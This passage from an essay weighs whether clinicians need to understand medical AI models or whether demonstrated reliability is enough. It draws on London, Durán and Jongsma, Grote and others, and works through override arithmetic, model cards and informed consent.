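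Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items of information that the makers have had to provide since January 2025. They include who built and paid for a tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its makers monitor it. Officials called the requirement a "model card". With this information, the chemotherapy patient's doctors could have answered most of the questions they were unable to answer.

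A final rule known as HTI-5, announced on October 26, 2026, removes the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The government had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it did not keep the model cards. The rule generally takes effect 60 days after publication, on December 27, 2026, and some parts take effect on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Companies may still publish the information, and those that want to avoid device regulation still have a reason to follow the FDA's recommendations.

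According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, one reason the government gave for the proposed change was that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness. This is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because the requirement was less than a year old at the time and, as Healthcare Dive had reported, makers needed to open the information only to a limited set of identified users. A card that most doctors never see is unlikely to change their decisions, but it could still help the hospital staff who choose a model and set its threshold.

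### Understanding, or the means to seek it

Nyrup and Robinson judge understanding by whether people can draw the inferences they need. By that standard, a model card does not improve a doctor's understanding if the doctor has no time to open it. Several of the Dutch clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model, and one expected people to pay little attention to references.

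A kidney specialist at the second hospital could still use the document's list of inputs to discover, in an afternoon, that the kidney model depends on a code their colleagues often omit. Nobody there could discover this without such a list.

An experiment could measure how much doctors learn about a model from documents. At a hospital new to the model, researchers could give one group of doctors only its scores, a second group the scores and a two-page description, and a third group both of these and an hour with a clinician who had helped to build the model. All three groups would then review a set of scores, some of them wrong because of local coding, and mark the ones they distrusted. If the second group did as well as the third, good documents would be enough, but if only the third did well, hospitals would need people who can answer questions. Neither the Dutch interviews nor the philosophical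 proposals include such a test.

For an on-call doctor, the most useful result of this documentation might be a single line beside the score, such as "Chronic kidney disease is often missing from our records, so check earlier creatinine results." She could act on that in a minute. But someone at her hospital would first have to read the developers' document, compare it with local practice and write the line, then check it again after every update.

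## Is understanding needed if the model has been shown to work?

A warning beside the kidney score is useful only if the doctor should sometimes doubt the score. Reliabilists think careful testing would help her patients more than anything she could learn about the model. They also think a hospital can use a model nobody understands if the model's record is good enough.

### The comparison with drugs

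The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, and Grote credits him with stating it first for medical machine learning. London starts with treatments that doctors used without knowing how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effect, and after half a century of use they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) repeat both examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* but disagree with his conclusion.

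He then argues that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

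London argues that a good trial justifies using a treatment, whether or not anyone can explain the result, and that the same should hold for models. His reason is that models learn associations, and a list of associations doesn't tell a doctor what would happen if she intervened. Her own hunches also rest on associations that nobody can inspect. He therefore wants researchers to compare models with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. He wants hospitals to use each model only for the task it did well on in a trial, and to keep auditing it. He calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some offsetting benefit.

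A high AUROC on old records would not meet this standard, and neither the pulmonary hypertension model nor Sepsis Watch meets it yet.

London also interprets the pneumonia model differently from its makers. In London's view, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was correct for patients who received standard treatment, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to admit, a task for which nobody had validated it. Because the records came from treated patients, anyone who asked what conclusions they could support might have noticed this without reading the model. But that reasoning would not have shown which patients the model put in danger. Caruana and colleagues found the effects of asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain by reading the model's terms, whereas a trial could have exposed the fault only by letting the model send some of these patients home.

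### Four grounds for relying on an opaque model

London says little about what should count as a reliable model before a trial. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer an answer called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek had developed for computer simulations. A doctor may believe a model's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They list four kinds of evidence, which a hospital might apply like this:

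| Condition | What it involves | A possible check on dose-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Do its doses match worked cases, and how did patients given those doses fare? |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result is an artefact of the model | Do the doses change if developers retrain it from a different starting point? |
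| Record of use | Past successes and failures | What errors have other hospitals reported? |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists' judgement of the system and its results | Do oncologists consider the doses suitable for local patients? |

In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, De Boer and Kudina (2022) are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was trained on data from a single New York hospital. They describe its use in Taiwan, where patients often receive lower doses than Americans to limit side effects. Oncologists there noticed that the program favoured American prescribing. They had to interpret its suggestions critically, so it did not save the time and money its promoters had projected.

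Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity, because a doctor needs some reason to believe the program that produces the explanation, which may be just as opaque as the model. This is a fair objection to heat maps, but it has little force against a points card, which needs no separate program to explain it, or a counterfactual, which anyone can check by running the model again. Durán and Jongsma later accept transparency as a further sign of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

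Grote finds the four conditions sensible but too vague, since they set no minimum for accuracy or robustness. The formal definition is also weak, because it requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that had been lucky so far. If the unreliable system is right half the time, a model that is right 55% of the time would count as reliable.

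### Does a good record transfer to the next hospital?

Grote's main objection to London is that the results of a drug trial generalize better to other hospitals than the results of a trial of a model. A tablet contains the same substance everywhere, and if a trial included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug's average effect will hold for their own patients. Philosophers dispute how safe that assumption is, even for drugs. A model's accuracy can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses a different camera or codes patient records differently.

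The comparison with drugs is harder still for some products. Epic trains the second version of its sepsis model on each hospital's own patients, so a trial at one hospital tests a different set of decision trees from the one used at the next. The trial would be more a test of Epic's training method than of a fixed product like a drug.

London can reply that he asks for tests on several varied datasets and for continued audits, so a hospital that followed his view would test the model locally. That is a good reply for common conditions, but a model's record is harder to establish for rare diseases. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246). If 5% of its patients develop the disease, it must follow about 5,000 patients. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, it would need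 to follow about 2.5 million, which is more than any hospital has.

### When the doctor disagrees

Grote also points out that good average performance doesn't show whether the model is right about the patient in front of the doctor, or when she should override it. An invented example shows how much this matters. A model and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 head scans show a bleed. The model is right on 95% of them and the doctor, working alone, on 85%. On ten scans, both are wrong.

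| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 140 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 10 |

They disagree on 180 scans, and the model is right on 140 of them. If the doctor always defers, she gets 950 right. If she overrides the model in a share h of the 40 cases where she is right, and a share f of the 140 where she is wrong, the total is

950 + 40h − 140f

Overriding therefore helps only if h is more than 3.5 times f.

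| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0 of 140 | 950 |
| 30 of 40 | 14 of 140 | 966 |
| 30 of 40 | 42 of 140 | 938 |
| 40 of 40 | 140 of 140 | 850 |

In the third row, the doctor corrects 30 of the model's errors but still does worse than a colleague who always defers to it. To do better than the colleague, she would need more than half of her overrides to be right, and only 30 of 72 are. This is the strongest point in the reliabilists' favour, because an explanation that only makes doctors more willing to disagree with the model would lead to more deaths.

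The result changes if the model does worse at another hospital. Suppose it is right on only 800 scans there, the doctor is still right on 850, and both are wrong on the same 30. She is right in 170 of their 290 disagreements, so ignoring the model would be better than always deferring to it.

It also changes when one error is worse than the other. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, a doctor who suspects a bleed should override a negative result whenever her chance of being right is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the original example, she is right in 22% of disagreements. If that rate also holds when she suspects a bleed and the model's result is negative, she should order the second scan every time, even if she knows nothing about how the model works.

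To do better than general rules, a clinician needs information that lets her tell the model's errors from her own. Some of this information isn't about the model, such as the fact that a blood sample came from the wrong patient. A hospital that considers demonstrated reliability sufficient could also record every override, find out which kinds were right, and turn them into tested rules. But someone would first have to suspect which details mattered enough to record.

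### Do people ask more of machines than of doctors?

If doctors are opaque too, it may be unfair to demand explanations only from models, as John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). People can usually give reasons for a decision, but those reasons do not reveal the brain processes that produced it. Zerilli and colleagues think a similar account of an algorithm, in terms of what it "believed" and was trying to do, should be enough. An article by the British Psychological Society describes psychologists who reach a similar conclusion because they think people only imagine they understand human decision-makers. The article adds that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

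Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stabilising system, which pushed the nose down. The explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing is true, but it would not have helped anyone prevent another crash. Engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. People can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than a brain's, so they have more responsibility for the machine's design.

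They add that some networks may have no explanation in terms of beliefs. A network might recognise dogs using a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of a pixel, and nobody can say what the network "believes" when this quantity is high.

The aircraft example supports a demand on developers and investigators more than a demand for explanations at the bedside. Passengers did not need to know about the sensor if somebody competent had checked it. Engineers had also written the aircraft system's rules, whereas the design of a deep network shows how many layers it has but not what it has learned. Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept that the higher standard is a default that a large enough drawback can override, and London thinks lost accuracy is such a drawback.

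A better reason for a double standard in medicine is that a fault in a widely sold model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. This justifies more scrutiny before a model is released, but it does not show that the scrutiny has to take the form of an explanation to each user.

### Could a less accurate model do more good?

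Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque treatments can be worth using, but argue that the most accurate model will not necessarily help patients most. A prediction helps only if somebody acts on it sensibly. If clinicians do not use opaque models because they distrust them, patients gain nothing from the extra accuracy. Developers would then have a reason to build readable models even if clinicians' preference for them were just a prejudice.

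Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time alone. They follow an opaque model, which is right 95% of the time, in 40% of cases, and a readable model, which is right 92% of the time, in 90% of cases. If these cases are typical, the results are:

- opaque model: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 85 = 89%
- readable model: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 85 = 91.3%

The less accurate model does better here because doctors use it more than twice as often. With equal use, it would do worse.

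Hatherley and colleagues also argue that clinicians can have good reasons for their preference. They cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which some users wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to mark suspicious areas for a pathologist to check. For the second group, understanding why the tool had marked an area could matter more than its accuracy. This is reasonable if the pathologist still examines the rest of the slide, but if pathologists look only at the marked areas, a tool that misses tumours becomes dangerous.

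Their case needs evidence that readability changes what clinicians do. A trial could give one group of doctors an accurate opaque model and another a slightly less accurate readable one, then compare their decisions and their patients' outcomes. The closest evidence so far is discouraging. In the apartment-price experiments, people did not follow a model more closely when they could see its weights. Patients may not share clinicians' preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study whose participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

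A reliabilist can also reply that training or a better workflow would get as many clinicians to use the model without losing accuracy. Duke's nurses used a deep network they could not explain, after the team behind it had trained them and changed how they worked with emergency doctors. Such preparation takes time, and a readable model might need less of it. A fair trial would give clinicians using either kind of model the same training and record how long it took.

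*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, relatedly, that even approximate explanations of a model can improve users' understanding of how it behaves, make clinicians working with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. Experiments with clinicians support the claim that these benefits can occur, but not that they usually do.

### Learning from a model's reasons

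Lim and colleagues argue that doctors who see a model's reasons can also improve their own judgement, much as they would by arguing with a colleague. They call this critical engagement. A trial that lasts a few months could miss this benefit.

In their example, a doctor plans treatment X, but a transparent model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the model had wrongly linked ethnicity to a disease, and keep to her plan. If the model had been opaque and she had deferred to it, the first patient would still have received treatment Y, but the doctor would have learned nothing she could use with the next patient. Lim and colleagues quote Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who write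 that a disagreement with an unexplained system is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

The example works because the doctor checks the model's reason against other evidence. If she had read only that ethnicity mattered, she would not have known whether the link was genetic, social or an error in the data. Some reasons are also impossible for her to check. Lim and colleagues mention models that, unlike trained professionals, can detect a patient's race from X-rays, even after researchers had accounted for obvious clues such as tissue density.

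They argue that critical engagement is one reason to prefer a transparent model, but that greater accuracy or efficiency can outweigh it. They do not claim that transparency is necessary, and their argument covers only readable models and high-fidelity explanations.

There is a little evidence that people learn in this way. Grote cites an experiment by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which medical students learned from heat maps to look at signs they would otherwise have missed. We don't yet know whether this reduces diagnostic errors. Grote also worries that junior doctors who defer to opaque models may never become experts. Researchers could test both ideas by giving trainees either a transparent or an opaque model for a year and then assessing them without it. If those who had used the transparent model did better, a hospital would have a reason to accept a slightly less accurate model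 in order to train better doctors.

### What doctors owe their patients

Even a perfectly reliable prediction does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors who trust the same score could still make different choices for the sake of safety. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result but cannot by itself justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

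Funer (2022) argues in *Accuracy and Interpretability* that proven accuracy is enough for some decisions, but that decisions that involve values require insight into how the model produced its output. Medical knowledge comes from several methods that can serve different goals, and a recommendation may reflect a goal that the doctor and patient have not chosen.

Holm (2023) reaches a similar view in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. He accepts that validation can be enough, but argues that it isn't when doctor and patient have to decide together. In an example he takes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her that the model is usually right and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this above a less drastic operation.

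The example is persuasive, but the woman could learn much of what she needs to know without looking inside the network. She needs to know what the ranking is meant to maximise, and the developers could tell her in one sentence. If the network was trained to predict five-year survival, it may put a small gain in survival above everything else she cares about. She also needs to know how patients fared after each operation, which trials can show. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should offer several suitable treatments instead of one, and that doctors should explain what each would mean for the patient rather than how the algorithm works.

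The philosopher Kawamleh, whom Lim and colleagues cite among those who dispute the case for transparency, goes further, arguing that doctors can meet the existing legal standards for informed consent while using an opaque model. Human experts' criteria for a diagnosis are also opaque, yet patients can validly consent to the treatment they recommend. This is a strong argument against making explanations a condition of consent, but doctors may still need them for other purposes, such as noticing that a recommendation doesn't suit the patient.

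Doctors also have to answer for mistakes. Durán and Jongsma point out that a doctor can be responsible for using an MRI scanner without fully understanding how it works, and they think the same is true of AI. But a doctor can fairly take responsibility only if she has a real chance to disagree with the model. De Boer and Kudina warn that doctors may lose the confidence to disagree if they come to regard models as objective, and that using models well takes experience and specialist knowledge. A hospital that expects its doctors to defer to a model should therefore accept more of the blame when the model is wrong.

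### Clinicians who improve the test

Reliabilism does not remove the need for understanding, because a model's record is only as reliable as the test that produced it. A test at another English hospital might have missed the leak in the early pulmonary hypertension model, because staff there may have had the same coding habit. Explaining the leak required a clinician's knowledge of referrals.

This counts as expert knowledge on Durán and Jongsma's list, and it made the validation worth trusting. They want clinicians and data experts to work closely together, but don't expect clinicians to understand the algorithm fully. London's randomised trial would probably have exposed the leak too, since a model that flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease can do little to speed up their diagnosis. But the disease is so rare that the trial could have taken years.

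Clinicians can also improve a test by identifying patients for whom the model might fail. For example, a clinician who knows that intravenous fluid dilutes creatinine could ask for the kidney model to be tested separately on patients who have just received several litres of fluid. If the model does badly, the hospital can switch off its score for those patients, so the doctor on call no longer has to work out when to override it. This protects patients only from failures that somebody thought to test for.
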